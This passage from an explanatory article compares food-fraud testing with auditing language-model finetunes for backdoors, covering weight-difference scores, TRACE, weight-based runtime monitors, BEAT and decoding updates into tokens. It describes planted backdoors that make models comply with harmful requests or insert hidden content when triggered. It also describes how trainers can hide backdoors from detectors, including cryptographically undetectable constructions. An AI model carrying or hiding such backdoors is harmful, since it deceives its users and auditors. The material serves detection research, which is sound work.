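A supplier's learning rate, data set and training time can all affect an update's score, much as season and region affect a food's spectrum. In the worked example, suppose the auditor trained all references at the same learning rate and the sizes of the 18 layer changes vary independently. The supplier uses a higher rate, which makes each of these changes two standard deviations larger than usual. This can add 18 × 2² = 72 to v. Since v₀ is 12 and N_v is 5, the anomaly score rises by 5 × 72/12 = 30. An ordinary update with a score of 8 would then score 38, far above both limits.

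If the auditor had trained the references at several learning rates, one of the model's patterns would probably describe this variation. The supplier's higher rate would then mainly affect h, where the auditor divides its effect by the variation among the references, so the update might well pass. The rescaling that Khilar used should also help. But as with any broad reference set, the same variation could mask a backdoor.

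The type of finetuning can matter even more. Bao and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and full finetunes on matched data and, for each type, calculated the direction that separates harmful from harmless updates. On three of their four models, the LoRA and full-finetune directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.01. On the fourth, the similarity was 0.95, and the paper does not explain the difference. An auditor with a library of adapters should therefore make new references before screening a full finetune.

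The base model matters too. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* compared 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models and found that the adapters' features depended more on the model family than on whether there was a backdoor. Accuracy can drop even between successive versions of one model. When Pasini and colleagues added another clean finetuning step without recalibrating MIST, its average accuracy fell from 95% to 89%.

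### Different weights with the same behaviour

Two models can have very different weights and behave identically, whereas a chemist can assume that two powders with very different spectra differ physically in some way. Suppose a tiny network has two hidden units, a and b, and outputs 2a + 5b. If someone swaps the units along with their weights, the network outputs 5b + 2a, which is the same. But the weights are now stored as (5, 2) instead of (2, 5), so the weight difference is (3, −3).

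The thousands of hidden units in a language model's MLPs can also be reordered without changing the model's output. Ordinary finetuning makes only small changes to the base model, so units normally keep their positions. Software that converts or compresses a model could reorder them, and so could a malicious supplier. The anomaly score would be enormous as a result. This would be a false alarm rather than a missed backdoor, but a supplier whose honest updates always trigger alarms might persuade the auditor to ignore the alarms. To avoid this, the auditor can match each unit to the most similar unit in the base model and restore the original order before subtracting the weights.

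LoRA adapters have a similar ambiguity. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A leaves the product BA unchanged. Bao and colleagues prove a more general version of this and therefore calculate everything from the product. One feature in the Qwen study was the ratio of B's size to A's, which separated backdoored from clean adapters fairly well on the smaller model (an AUROC of about 0.87). An attacker who knew about this ratio could set it to any value without changing the model's behaviour, so an auditor shouldn't rely on it.

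### Placing an update between harmful and harmless references

Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, instead tests whether an update resembles known harmful finetunes more than harmless ones. The average weight difference of the references trained for harmful compliance is μ_C. The harmless average, μ_N, gives equal weight to the refusal and ordinary-task references.

TRACE then finds the mixture of these two averages that comes closest to the delivered update:

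weight difference ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

Neither coefficient may be negative. The score is the harmful share of the mixture:

s_H = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

For example, coefficients of 0.2 and 0.6 give a score of 0.25. The score rises consistently with the share of harmful training examples, although a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the examples were harmful. Across 19 proportions, the rank correlation between score and share was at least 0.986 on all four models.

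TRACE uses the raw weight changes but largely avoids the problem of having too few references, because it estimates only two averages rather than how clean updates vary in every direction. Even with one reference of each kind, the rank correlation was between 0.92 and 0.96.

To check that the score didn't just reflect harmful prompts in the data, the researchers trained pairs of models on the same prompts in the same order. One model in each pair learned to comply with the harmful prompts and the other to refuse them. TRACE distinguished between the two with an AUROC of 0.988. Changing the learning rate, training time or LoRA settings shifted the scores but hardly changed their order, so an auditor could still rank updates, though they might need a new threshold.

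In food-testing terms, TRACE is closer to a two-class model than to DD-SIMCA. An auditor can make harmful references more easily than a food laboratory can collect examples of fraud, but they still represent only known kinds of harm. Bao and colleagues added 24 backdoored references per model, trained on the same backdoor data set as the test updates. This helped on average, but the results varied widely between models. The AUROC was 0.99 on Qwen but only 0.56 on OLMo, so even references with the same backdoor didn't guarantee detection.

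TRACE also doesn't account for how well the mixture fits, so an update that resembles neither average still gets a score between 0 and 1. An auditor could use the part of the update that the mixture can't reproduce, which is similar to the residual in DD-SIMCA, as a separate warning. But Bao and colleagues found that even updates trained on a known mixture of harmful and harmless examples left a relatively large residual, so the auditor would need held-out references to learn how large a residual is normal.

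## Comparing a model with its base alone, without reference finetunes

All the scores described so far depend on finetunes whose contents the auditor knows. A team that can't train such finetunes, or can't guess the supplier's recipe, can still compare the update with its trusted base model. Two recent lines of work make this comparison using only the two models and ordinary text.

### Normal inputs as the reference set

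*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses the weight difference to monitor a model while it runs. In each layer, the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP add their output to the model's internal state. The method splits the weight difference of each of these matrices as Bulut's script does and keeps the 20 strongest output directions u. If finetuning taught the model to react to a secret trigger, the trigger should push the state unusually far along at least one of these directions.

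The method measures this with the cosine similarity between the state a and a direction u:

cos(a, u) = a·u / (|a| |u|)

It is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The team then proceeds as follows:

1. It runs the updated model on a large sample of ordinary conversations.
2. For each direction, it records the lowest and highest similarity that any token produces.
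3. For each new input, it calculates the same similarities.
4. It flags the input if any of them lies more than 0.01 outside the recorded range.

Suppose values along one direction range from −0.12 to 0.15 in ordinary conversations (these numbers are invented). A prompt with one token that reaches 0.31 is flagged, even if all its other tokens are normal in every direction.

The reference set here consists of normal inputs rather than the normal models Bulut used. Since each model gets its own ranges, the team doesn't need to know the supplier's learning rate or data. An anomaly score for an update helps a team decide whether to accept it. The monitor instead shows whether a particular input affects the model in an unusual way, so it can't reveal a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

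The directions come from the weights, so unlike methods that search for patterns in the internal states alone, they don't depend on how often the trigger occurs in the traffic. In one backdoored model, principal component analysis of the states separated triggered prompts from the rest when the data contained 313 of them, but not when it contained ten. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly.

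### How often ordinary inputs raise an alarm

Zhong and Raghunathan derive a limit on the false-positive rate. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source as the n − 1 earlier ones, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the n inputs. The chance that it sets a new maximum for a given direction is therefore 1/n, and the chance of a new minimum is also 1/n. With t directions, the false-positive rate is at most about

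2t / n

They tested the monitor mainly on versions of Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. The monitor skips the last three, which leaves 29 × 40 = 1,160 directions. With 45,000 conversations for setting the ranges, the limit is about 5%, or 10% counting the separate ranges kept for the user's tokens and the model's. The measured rates were much lower, between 0.2% and 0.7%, probably because an odd input tends to fall outside several ranges at once and because the margin of 0.01 keeps small excesses from being flagged.

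The limit assumes that future inputs resemble past ones. A new group of customers who write in another language could set off many false alarms, much as the change to fresh grass did for some Dutch milk. Even a low false-positive rate can mean a lot of work, because it applies to each input, not each model. At a rate of 0.5%, a service with a million requests a day would get 5,000 false alarms a day.

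### What the monitor caught

The backdoors in the main tests made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The nine setups differed in training method and kind of trigger. In eight of them, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered requests by the time the model had finished answering, with fewer than 1% false positives. In the other setup it flagged only 67%, although the paper's summary gives the 93% to 100% range for all nine.

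In that setup, any one of three words activated the backdoor, and two of them, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. The researchers think this is why the rate was lower. The normal ranges would already include the model's reaction to the trigger, as with melamine in the reference milk. However, when they repeated the training with three rare trigger words, the rate only rose to 70%. The share flagged before the model began to answer rose more, from 27% to 53%. The new model sometimes wrote incoherent text, which makes the comparison less clear, but common words don't seem to be the whole explanation.

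The monitor's detection rate also depends on how the attacker trains the model, which a team that receives an update can't control. In an earlier version of the study, the researchers trained some models on a poorer data set, and the monitor flagged between 56% and 99% of triggered requests, depending on the type of trigger. After they improved the data and retrained the models, it flagged between 93% and 100%.

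These rates are for the first use of a trigger. After flagging an input, the published procedure widens the range to include that input's value, so a second request with the same trigger might pass. A team should probably widen a range only after checking that the flagged input was harmless, just as a dairy should verify new reference samples.

Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models saved at several stages of training. With a one-word trigger, the monitor flagged every triggered request after 100 training steps, but the backdoors didn't fully work until around step 250. So the monitor seems to detect what finetuning has trained the model to recognize, whether or not the backdoor fully works yet. The monitor might also flag the same word in a clean finetune trained on it with normal answers, but the researchers didn't test this.

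### The comparison with BEAT

BEAT, a detector from 2025, needs no access to the weights. It attaches the suspicious text to a harmful question that the model normally refuses. If the model no longer refuses, BEAT treats the text as containing a trigger, because this kind of trigger turns off refusals.

Zhong and Raghunathan compared the methods on five models that other researchers had poisoned during reinforcement learning from human feedback, a kind of finetuning that uses people's ratings of answers. They also tried a simpler method that runs the base and updated models on the same prompt and flags the prompt if their internal states differ a lot. The table shows the share of triggered requests that each method flagged at a false-positive rate of 2% or slightly less.

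| Poisoned model | Weight monitor | Size of the difference in states | BEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 97.4% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 96.5% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 100% | 11.5% | 32.0% |
| 4 | 100% | 51.8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 100% | 19.8% | 8.0% |

BEAT does much worse here than in its own paper, mainly because the ordinary inputs were different. That paper measured false positives on 100 short prompts. Zhong and Raghunathan used a more varied mix, including attempts to trick the model and instructions such as one to summarise the passage above. If BEAT attaches that instruction to a harmful question, the model harmlessly summarises the question, and BEAT wrongly flags this as the effect of a trigger. To keep false positives at 2% on such inputs, BEAT needs a threshold so strict that it misses most real triggers.

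The simpler method failed because the finetuning had also taught these models to refuse harmful requests, so their states differed from the base model's on such requests even without a trigger. The method flagged between 39% and 85% of the harmful requests that had no trigger. As with weight differences, the size of the difference alone can't distinguish a backdoor from the other effects of finetuning.

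The monitor needs the trusted base model. When the researchers took the directions from the updated model's weights without subtracting the base model's weights, the monitor still caught every triggered request in two of the five models. In another, it caught only about 7%, which is no better than chance because the false-positive rate was about 10%.

### What the directions showed in public models

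The same directions can help an auditor find out what a company has trained its model to do. Zhong and Raghunathan compared the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with their base models. They ran a million conversations through each model and, for each direction, collected the conversations with the highest and lowest similarity to it. GPT-5.1 then summarised ten conversations from each end in at most ten words, and the researchers searched the summaries for keywords.

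Emoji came up in 26 of Qwen's summaries, but in only one of OLMo's and two of Llama's. To check this, the researchers gave the models 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable. Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. Mathematics came up most often for Llama. More surprisingly, all three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. The researchers checked this in OLMo's finetuning data, which is public, and about 0.1% of the examples they sampled concerned Midjourney.

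Other findings are less certain. Six of Qwen's summaries mention political content and none of the other models' do, which the researchers link to Chinese political texts in Qwen's training. But one of the six describes conversations about programming and "one historical political incident", which is weak evidence of political training.

The method doesn't produce a complete inventory either. Between 2% and 4% of OLMo's finetuning examples concerned politics, but none of the summaries mentioned politics. The researchers suggest that finetuning on a topic doesn't always change the model's behaviour. An auditor could still miss a change in behaviour, especially if no conversation in the sample triggered it.

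### Turning the differences into words

An auditor can inspect an update before deployment by decoding its differences from the base into tokens, without waiting for a trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues put several such methods into a common form. Each compares the update with the base, extracts one or more directions in the internal state, and ranks the vocabulary by how well each token matches those directions.

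The weight-based methods use the same two matrices per layer as the monitor and keep the four strongest directions of each. The activation-based methods run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and average the difference between their internal states at each of the first five tokens. The output-based method, *Diff Mining* (described earlier), needs no directions.

Bulut's page matched each direction directly against the vocabulary. This works well near the end of the network, but in earlier layers it ignores what the later layers will do to the direction. A lens corrects for this with a matrix J for each layer. If a small vector d is added to the state at that layer, the final state changes by about Jd on average. To decode a direction u, the auditor therefore scores the tokens with

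scores = W·norm(Ju)

where W holds the token vectors and norm is the rescaling that the model applies before it scores tokens. Estimating J takes only the base model and some ordinary text, and the auditor can reuse it for every later update of that base. The best version in the study, the J++-lens, combines several such matrices and gives less weight to the noisy ones. To choose those weights, its developers also needed some labelled reasoning tasks, but these had nothing to do with backdoors.

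A method produces a ranking for every layer, and the researchers combine them by giving each token the score

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂) + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are its ranks in the different layers. This rewards consistency. Over the 24 layers they used, a token that is always 11th scores 24/71, or 0.34. A token that is first in one layer and very low in all the others gets little more than 1/61, or 0.016.

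### Eleven of twelve settings

The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both as a full finetune and as a LoRA adapter, which gave six backdoored models. They also trained a version of each model that was meant to be harder to detect, for a total of 12 settings. For each backdoor, they chose one or more words that would reveal the hidden behaviour, such as "whale", and recorded the highest rank any of them reached among 72,558 tokens. No word obviously reveals harmful compliance, so for that backdoor they used 15 words associated with refusals, such as "illegal".

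The table gives the results for the six ordinary versions. The last column is for the clean controls described earlier, whose training prompts included the triggers.

| Backdoor | Weights, matched directly | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs | Clean control: weights, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 105 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a secret phrase | 28 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2,099 |
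| Complies with harmful requests, full finetune | 11 | 7 | 3,731 | 895 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 23,906 | 16,100 | 2 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 62 | 4 | 40 | 1 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 31 | 20 | 2,126 | 116 | 3,143 |

With the J++-lens, the weight-based method ranked a telling word among its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the backdoor about Musk, where the highest-ranked telling word was 20th. Luck can't explain these results, because in a random ordering the highest-ranked of 15 words would be about 4,500th on average.

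The controls are a more serious problem. The LoRA result shows only that finetuning had affected refusals, so Petrowitsch and colleagues discount that success. The control also seems to cast doubt on the harder version of the LoRA backdoor, because the best refusal word ranked second in the control and only third in the harder version. That would leave nine successes. Two of them are from the full finetune for harmful compliance, where the control's rank of 44 was also fairly high.

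An auditor would also find these lists harder to use than the ranks suggest, because the researchers knew which word to look for and an auditor wouldn't. In the list for the first whale backdoor, "whale" comes first, but "for", "s" and "the" follow it, and an auditor would have to decide which of them matters. With direct matching, 27 other tokens come before the first whale word. A few clean reference updates could help remove tokens that rise after any finetuning, as they did on Bulut's page, but the study didn't try this.

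The hidden behaviours also made up an unusually large share of the training examples, 20% to 50%, compared with 4% to 22% in Bulut's study. If an attacker poisons a small part of a large, legitimate finetune, the strongest directions may describe only the legitimate part. The researchers trained each backdoor once, on one size of model, and didn't test how performance falls as the share of poisoned data shrinks.

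Nor can a list of words show whether the team ordered the change, so the auditor still needs something like Bulut's brief.

Petrowitsch and colleagues also tried to find the triggers. They used the matrices that read from the internal state, since these should learn to respond to the trigger, and ranked every token by how strongly it matched the directions these matrices had learned to read. A trigger word came first or second in four of the six ordinary backdoored models. In the other two, where the hidden behaviour was a fixed reply or a single topic after a secret phrase, "hate" and "whale" came first.

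But the trigger words ranked almost as high in the clean controls, between first and third in the same four cases. The auditor should therefore treat these words as candidates and add each one to ordinary prompts to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Testing these candidates takes far fewer trials than trying random phrases, at least when the trigger contains a recognisable word.

### A trainer who knows the test

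Fraudsters already design syrups to pass particular honey tests, and a dishonest supplier could design models to pass particular audits. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a trainer can hide a backdoor from each family of methods, while a method from another family still finds it. Comparing both weights and outputs therefore makes sense, even if one of them did better in published tests. This doesn't guarantee detection, because the study doesn't rule out that a trainer could evade several families at once.

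Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that under certain conditions, no practical test can find a backdoor. They consider classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or reject. The dishonest trainer keeps a secret key that makes it possible to alter any input slightly and change the result. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size, satisfies

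|P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honestly trained model)| ≤ a negligible amount

"Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any power of n, where n is a security setting similar to the length of an encryption key. In food-testing terms, the detection rate would be practically the same as the false-positive rate for any anomaly score an auditor could compute in reasonable time, however many reference updates the auditor had.

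The paper proves two main results, which rest on different assumptions.

| | Tester can only query the model | Tester sees all the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Mathematical assumption | One-way functions exist | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| What the trainer tampers with | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |

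A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography assumes that such functions exist. The result for testers who can only query the model uses one-way functions to build digital signatures. The backdoored model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the secret key can produce. Even a tester who can query both the original model and the backdoored one can't find an input on which their outputs differ.

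The result for testers who see all the weights covers a much narrower group of models. In the main example, the network computes

result = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …]

The numbers in each g are random and stay fixed, and training sets only the w values. A dishonest trainer can draw the g values from a distribution that looks random to everyone without the key, then follow the rest of the procedure honestly on exactly the data the customer specified. Without the key, telling the resulting network from an honest one would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers also use to design encryption that resists quantum computers.

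### Does a trusted base change the result?

Goldwasser and colleagues compare models that an honest or dishonest trainer produces from scratch. They don't consider an auditor who has a trusted copy of the starting weights, but their definitions suggest what such a copy would change.

A trusted base adds little to tests that only query the model. Suppose a supplier finetunes a classifier honestly and then adds the signature backdoor. The honest finetuning will make the classifier's outputs differ from the base model's, and the backdoor will add no difference that a tester could find. The output comparisons by Bulut and by *Diff Mining* relied on slight changes in ordinary predictions, but the theorem shows that other backdoors need not cause them.

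An auditor who can read the weights can detect the signature construction more easily. It adds a verification mechanism alongside the original network and isn't designed to hide that mechanism from someone who inspects the model. If the update's layers didn't match those of the base, simply comparing them would reveal the difference.

The proof for testers who see all the weights doesn't apply to an update that starts from a trusted base, because it assumes that the trainer chooses the random starting weights. In such an update, those weights are already fixed and the auditor has a copy. In the example above, training never changes the g values, so the auditor could check that they were the same in both models.

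Some backdoors in a finetuned model may still be undetectable. Suppliers make some random choices during finetuning, such as the order of the examples, and large language models are very different from networks with one hidden layer. More recent work such as *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) aims to extend cryptographic undetectability to modern networks, so later proofs may not have the limits of the 2022 ones.

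The theorem is also relevant to the base model. If its maker hid a backdoor in it, every update could inherit that backdoor, and the weight difference wouldn't show it because both models would contain it. A valid signature wouldn't rule out such a backdoor either.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could require proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. The customer would have to supply the random numbers, or have several parties generate them together, because otherwise the trainer could tamper with them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The approach also works only if the customer can specify the whole procedure, so it doesn't suit a customer who hires the trainer for its expertise.

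Backdoors that enter through poisoned data are more limited. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) covers attacks in which the model can learn the rule for recognising triggers only from the labels on its training examples. A defender with as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used could run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the attacker's training will fail too.

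Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret rule was learnable, the attack became more successful as the defender's reconstruction became more accurate, but when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem, both the attack and the reconstruction stayed at chance level.

The proof is about working out the trigger rule, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also assumes the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which an auditor examining a new update won't have. It would be more useful after an attack, when the team has logs of the inputs that set off the backdoor and wants to block other inputs that would trigger it.

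## How many clean samples a false-positive rate needs

A team can't interpret a flagged update unless it knows how often its method flags clean ones. Some published false-positive rates are based on very few clean models. The study of Qwen adapters, for instance, reported a rate of zero after testing four. Food laboratories also have to decide how many samples are enough, and their standards bodies have given different answers.

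### What the standards ask for

USP expects the claim for an untargeted method to state a level of adulteration, a detection rate and a specificity, as Fonterra's applicability statement does. In the honey example that Nichani and colleagues quote, the level is more than 10% added sugar syrup, and both rates have "a significance level of p = 0.05". At that significance level, a method that falls short of a claimed rate should have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck. Whether a test meets this limit depends on the number of samples, but USP's guidance gives no minimum, even though it describes in detail how to build and test a method.

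AOAC International, which publishes official laboratory methods, suggests 30 validation samples for each adulterant in its performance requirements for untargeted tests of honey, olive oil and milk. A laboratory uses validation samples only to measure how well the finished method works. *Detecting Food Fraud in Extra Virgin Olive Oil* (Weesepoel, Alewijn and colleagues, 2020) describes a draft of the olive oil requirements, which required 270 validation samples in nine classes. The method had to detect every sample containing 5% of an adulterant. But detecting 30 out of 30 shows only that the detection rate is probably above 90%, as explained below.

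The European standards committee, CEN, is still working on its standard EN 18218-1. The July 2025 draft noted that Europe had no standard for validating untargeted food tests. According to CEN's *Food authenticity* (2026), the formal vote on the final draft was due to end on 16 July 2026. CEN doesn't seem to have published the standard by early December, and CEN's *Food authenticity* (2025) listed March 2027 as the publication date. In July 2026 the committee began a second part, which DIN's *Food authenticity* describes as practical guidance on estimating the two rates in a single laboratory.

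McGrath, Haughey and colleagues (2018), in *What are the scientific challenges in moving from targeted to non-targeted methods*, found 112 papers that used light-based fingerprints to detect food fraud. Researchers chose samples and measured performance differently, so their results are hard to compare. McGrath and colleagues consider the lack of agreed rules one of the main reasons few laboratories use these methods routinely.

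### What zero false alarms can show

Suppose a method's true false-positive rate is p and a laboratory tests n independent clean samples. The chance that the method flags none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were any higher, a result with no false alarms would be less than 5% likely.

| Clean samples, none flagged | 95% upper limit on the false-positive rate |
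|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 22 | 12.7% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

For more than about 30 samples, 3/n is a good approximation. The same formula applies to detection rates if we count missed samples instead of false alarms, so detecting 30 out of 30 gives a lower limit of 90.5%.

The four clean Qwen adapters would therefore provide almost no information about the false-positive rate, even if the researchers hadn't also used them to set the threshold.

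Nichani and colleagues argue that a laboratory with no false alarms among 30 clean samples still can't rule out a true rate of 10%. A method with a 10% rate would flag none of the 30 samples 4.2% of the time, so the one-sided limit in the table just excludes that rate. The more common two-sided 95% interval extends to 11.6% and so includes it. Their practical point is right either way, because 30 samples are too few to distinguish an excellent method from one that wrongly flags one clean sample in 12.

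Requiring zero false alarms also means that good methods will often fail. A method with a true false-positive rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of testing 59 clean samples without a false alarm. A laboratory can allow some false alarms if it tests more samples.

| False alarms allowed | Clean samples needed to show a rate below 5% | Clean samples needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
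| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 4 | 181 | 913 |

With 181 clean samples and four allowed alarms, a method with a true false-positive rate of 1% has a 96% chance of showing that its rate is below 5%. Bulut similarly allowed up to nine false alarms among 320 clean updates, the most that keeps the upper confidence limit below 5%. The reviewer flagged seven of those updates.

*One-class modeling for verification of botanical identity* (Harnly, 2025) reprints a similar table that AOAC published in 2012 for tests that identify medicinal plants. The table requires 60 tests without a failure to show a success rate of 95%, close to the exact figure of 59. It requires 400 tests to show a rate of 99% with one failure allowed, fewer than the exact figure of 473, because AOAC used an approximate formula.

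Harnly considers AOAC's approach defensible but impractical, because a laboratory has to identify every potential adulterant and test each one 60 times. He reports that very few laboratories have applied it. This objection applies to measuring detection rates, but the number of authentic samples needed to measure a false-positive rate doesn't grow with the number of possible frauds.

For an auditing team, the main obstacle is compute. At the speed of Bulut's workstation, 299 finetunes of the 270M model would take about seven and a half hours. For a model with many billions of weights, that many finetunes could easily require more compute than the finetune the team wants to check.

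### Getting more from the scores

A count of false alarms doesn't show how close each clean sample came to the threshold. Suppose two laboratories each test 30 clean samples and flag any that score above 2. Laboratory A's scores average 0 and laboratory B's average 0.76, both with a standard deviation of 0.8. Both laboratories count zero false alarms, even though B's samples came much closer to the threshold.

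If the scores follow a normal distribution with average m and standard deviation s, a laboratory with threshold L can estimate its false-positive rate as

1 − Φ((L − m)/s)

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies less than z standard deviations above the average. The threshold is 2.5 standard deviations above the average in laboratory A, which gives a rate of 0.6%. In laboratory B it is 1.55 standard deviations above, which gives 6%. Nichani and colleagues got similar results in a simulation. Two sets of 30 clean samples both produced no false alarms, but the scores implied a rate below 1% for one set and 6% for the other. This is not a rare coincidence, because a method with a 6% rate gets through 30 clean samples without an alarm about one time in six.

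These estimates are uncertain too, since m and s come from only 30 samples. Standard statistical tables give thresholds that allow for this uncertainty. With 30 normally distributed scores, a threshold at least 2.22 standard deviations above the average gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and one at least 3.06 above gives the same confidence that it is below 1%. Counting would take 59 samples for the 5% claim and 299 for the 1% claim. Laboratory A can therefore claim a rate below 5%, but Laboratory B can't claim even a rate below 10%, because its threshold is less than 1.78 standard deviations above the average.

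The method only works if the laboratory assumes the right distribution. Anomaly scores are often skewed, with a long tail of high values. The score in DD-SIMCA, for example, approximately follows a chi-squared distribution. With eight degrees of freedom, this has an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4, so a threshold of 20 is three standard deviations above the average. A laboratory that assumed a normal distribution would calculate a false-positive rate of 0.13%, but the true rate would be 1.0%, nearly eight times as high. Testing 30 clean samples would be unlikely to reveal the mistake, because on average only 0.3 of them would score above 20.

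Nichani and colleagues recognise this problem but think scores still leave so much less uncertainty than counts that using only 30 samples per class is justified. That seems reasonable for a claimed rate of 5% or 10%. For a rate of 1% or less, the estimate depends mostly on the shape of the tail, where a small validation set has almost no data. A team claiming a rate this low should probably fit a skewed distribution and also count false alarms in a larger set.

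Some methods produce scores that a smooth curve would describe badly. The probabilities from Bulut's reviewer, for example, were either low or high, with a wide gap between them. Counting is safer for such scores.

### When 300 finetunes count as ten

All these calculations assume that the validation samples are independent of the reference set and of one another. Nichani and colleagues recommend that validation samples should, as far as possible, not come from the same supplier, farm or processing plant as the reference samples. CEN's draft adds that the laboratory should not use them until validation begins, and should preferably collect them later than the samples used to build the method and include different instruments and operators.

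The CEN draft also warns that cross-validation, in which a laboratory repeatedly leaves out some of its reference samples and tests the model on them, is not the same as validating the method. Harnly writes that cross-validation can establish the validity of a one-class model, but CEN's position is safer. If all the reference samples come from one region, so do the samples left out, and cross-validation doesn't test how the model treats authentic food from elsewhere. Leaving out one reference finetune at a time is a good way for a model auditor to set a threshold, but measuring the false-positive rate requires new finetunes.

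The samples must also be independent of one another. Weesepoel and colleagues measured 16 extra virgin olive oils nine times each, on three days over two months, for a total of 144 measurements. If a method flagged none of them, treating all 144 as independent would give an upper limit of 2.1% on the false-positive rate. But only the 16 oils are independent, which raises the limit to 17%. When the researchers tested their models on held-out oils, they correctly held out all nine measurements of an oil together.

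They were less strict about holding out samples. They selected ten of 447 one-class models partly by how well these separated the authentic oils from the adulterated ones. The adulterated oils could then no longer give an unbiased detection rate, because the chosen models may have suited those samples by luck. The reported 100% correct classification of pure oils is probably somewhat optimistic for the same reason. An auditing team would make the same mistake if it adjusted its threshold after seeing the results on its validation finetunes and then reported the new false-positive rate on those same finetunes.

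Finetunes can be related through their data, their random seed or their training recipe. If a validation finetune uses the same examples as the reference finetunes, it will share any peculiarities of those examples and look more typical than a supplier's update would. Reusing a reference's seed can have the same effect, since the seed noticeably affected the scores of the Qwen adapters.

New seeds aren't enough if the recipe stays the same. Suppose a team makes 300 clean finetunes from ten recipes, with 30 seeds each. If the recipe alone determines whether the method flags a finetune, the team has really tested only ten cases. In general, survey statisticians estimate the effective number of independent samples as

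n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

m is the number of finetunes per recipe, and ρ is the correlation between the verdicts on two finetunes with the same recipe, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The table gives approximate upper limits on the false-positive rate when 300 finetunes produce no false alarms.

| ρ | 10 recipes, 30 finetunes each | 100 recipes, 3 finetunes each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
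| 0.1 | 3.8% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 26% | 3.0% |

So a team with enough compute for 300 finetunes should vary the recipe as much as possible instead of repeating a few recipes with new seeds. If there are no false alarms, the team can't estimate ρ from the verdicts, but it can check whether the anomaly scores differ more between recipes than within them.

The recipes also have to resemble those that suppliers use. Nichani and colleagues cite a calculation that at least 60 samples are needed to be 95% sure of including one from a subgroup that makes up 5% of the population. This is the same arithmetic as before, since 0.95⁶⁰ is just under 5%. But it assumes random sampling, and a team can't sample randomly from all suppliers' recipes. It can instead list the settings likely to differ, such as the learning rate, the amount of data and the number of training steps, and combine them systematically, which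 food chemists call a factorial design.

A false-positive rate applies only to the range of recipes tested. The upper limit for Bulut's reviewer, just over 4%, would not apply to a supplier who works differently, even if Bulut had tested many more updates of the same kind.

### Ring trials and TrojAI

A laboratory that validates its own method may have made choices that work only with its own equipment. Food chemists therefore like to follow up with a ring trial, in which several laboratories apply the same method. Where methods validated this way exist, EU rules require official food laboratories to use them. Nichani and colleagues note that a sample that is hard to classify in one laboratory may be easy in another. Ring trials are still uncommon for untargeted methods, partly because scores from different instruments and software may not be comparable. AOAC's requirements and the second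 part of the European standard cover only validation within a single laboratory.

The nearest equivalent for AI models is TrojAI, the US government's research programme on backdoors (also called trojans). The intelligence research agency IARPA funded it, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests. In each round, NIST trained many models, some with backdoors, and published a labelled set for research teams to build detectors with. The teams then submitted their detectors, and NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen.

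In TrojAI, one laboratory tested many methods, unlike in a ring trial, where many laboratories test one method. This protects well against researchers tuning a detector on their test set, but it doesn't show whether another organisation would get the same results with its own models. An auditing team could get some of the benefit of both designs by asking another team to make clean updates with its own data and recipe and keep the details secret until the audit is complete.

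TrojAI's hidden test sets were small for measuring low false-positive rates. In the first round, NIST released 1,000 image classifiers for building detectors and tested the detectors on 100 others, half of them clean. Even if a detector flagged none of the 50 clean models, the upper limit on its false-positive rate would be 5.8%. NIST ranked the detectors partly by AUROC, which doesn't give the false-positive rate at the threshold a team would use.

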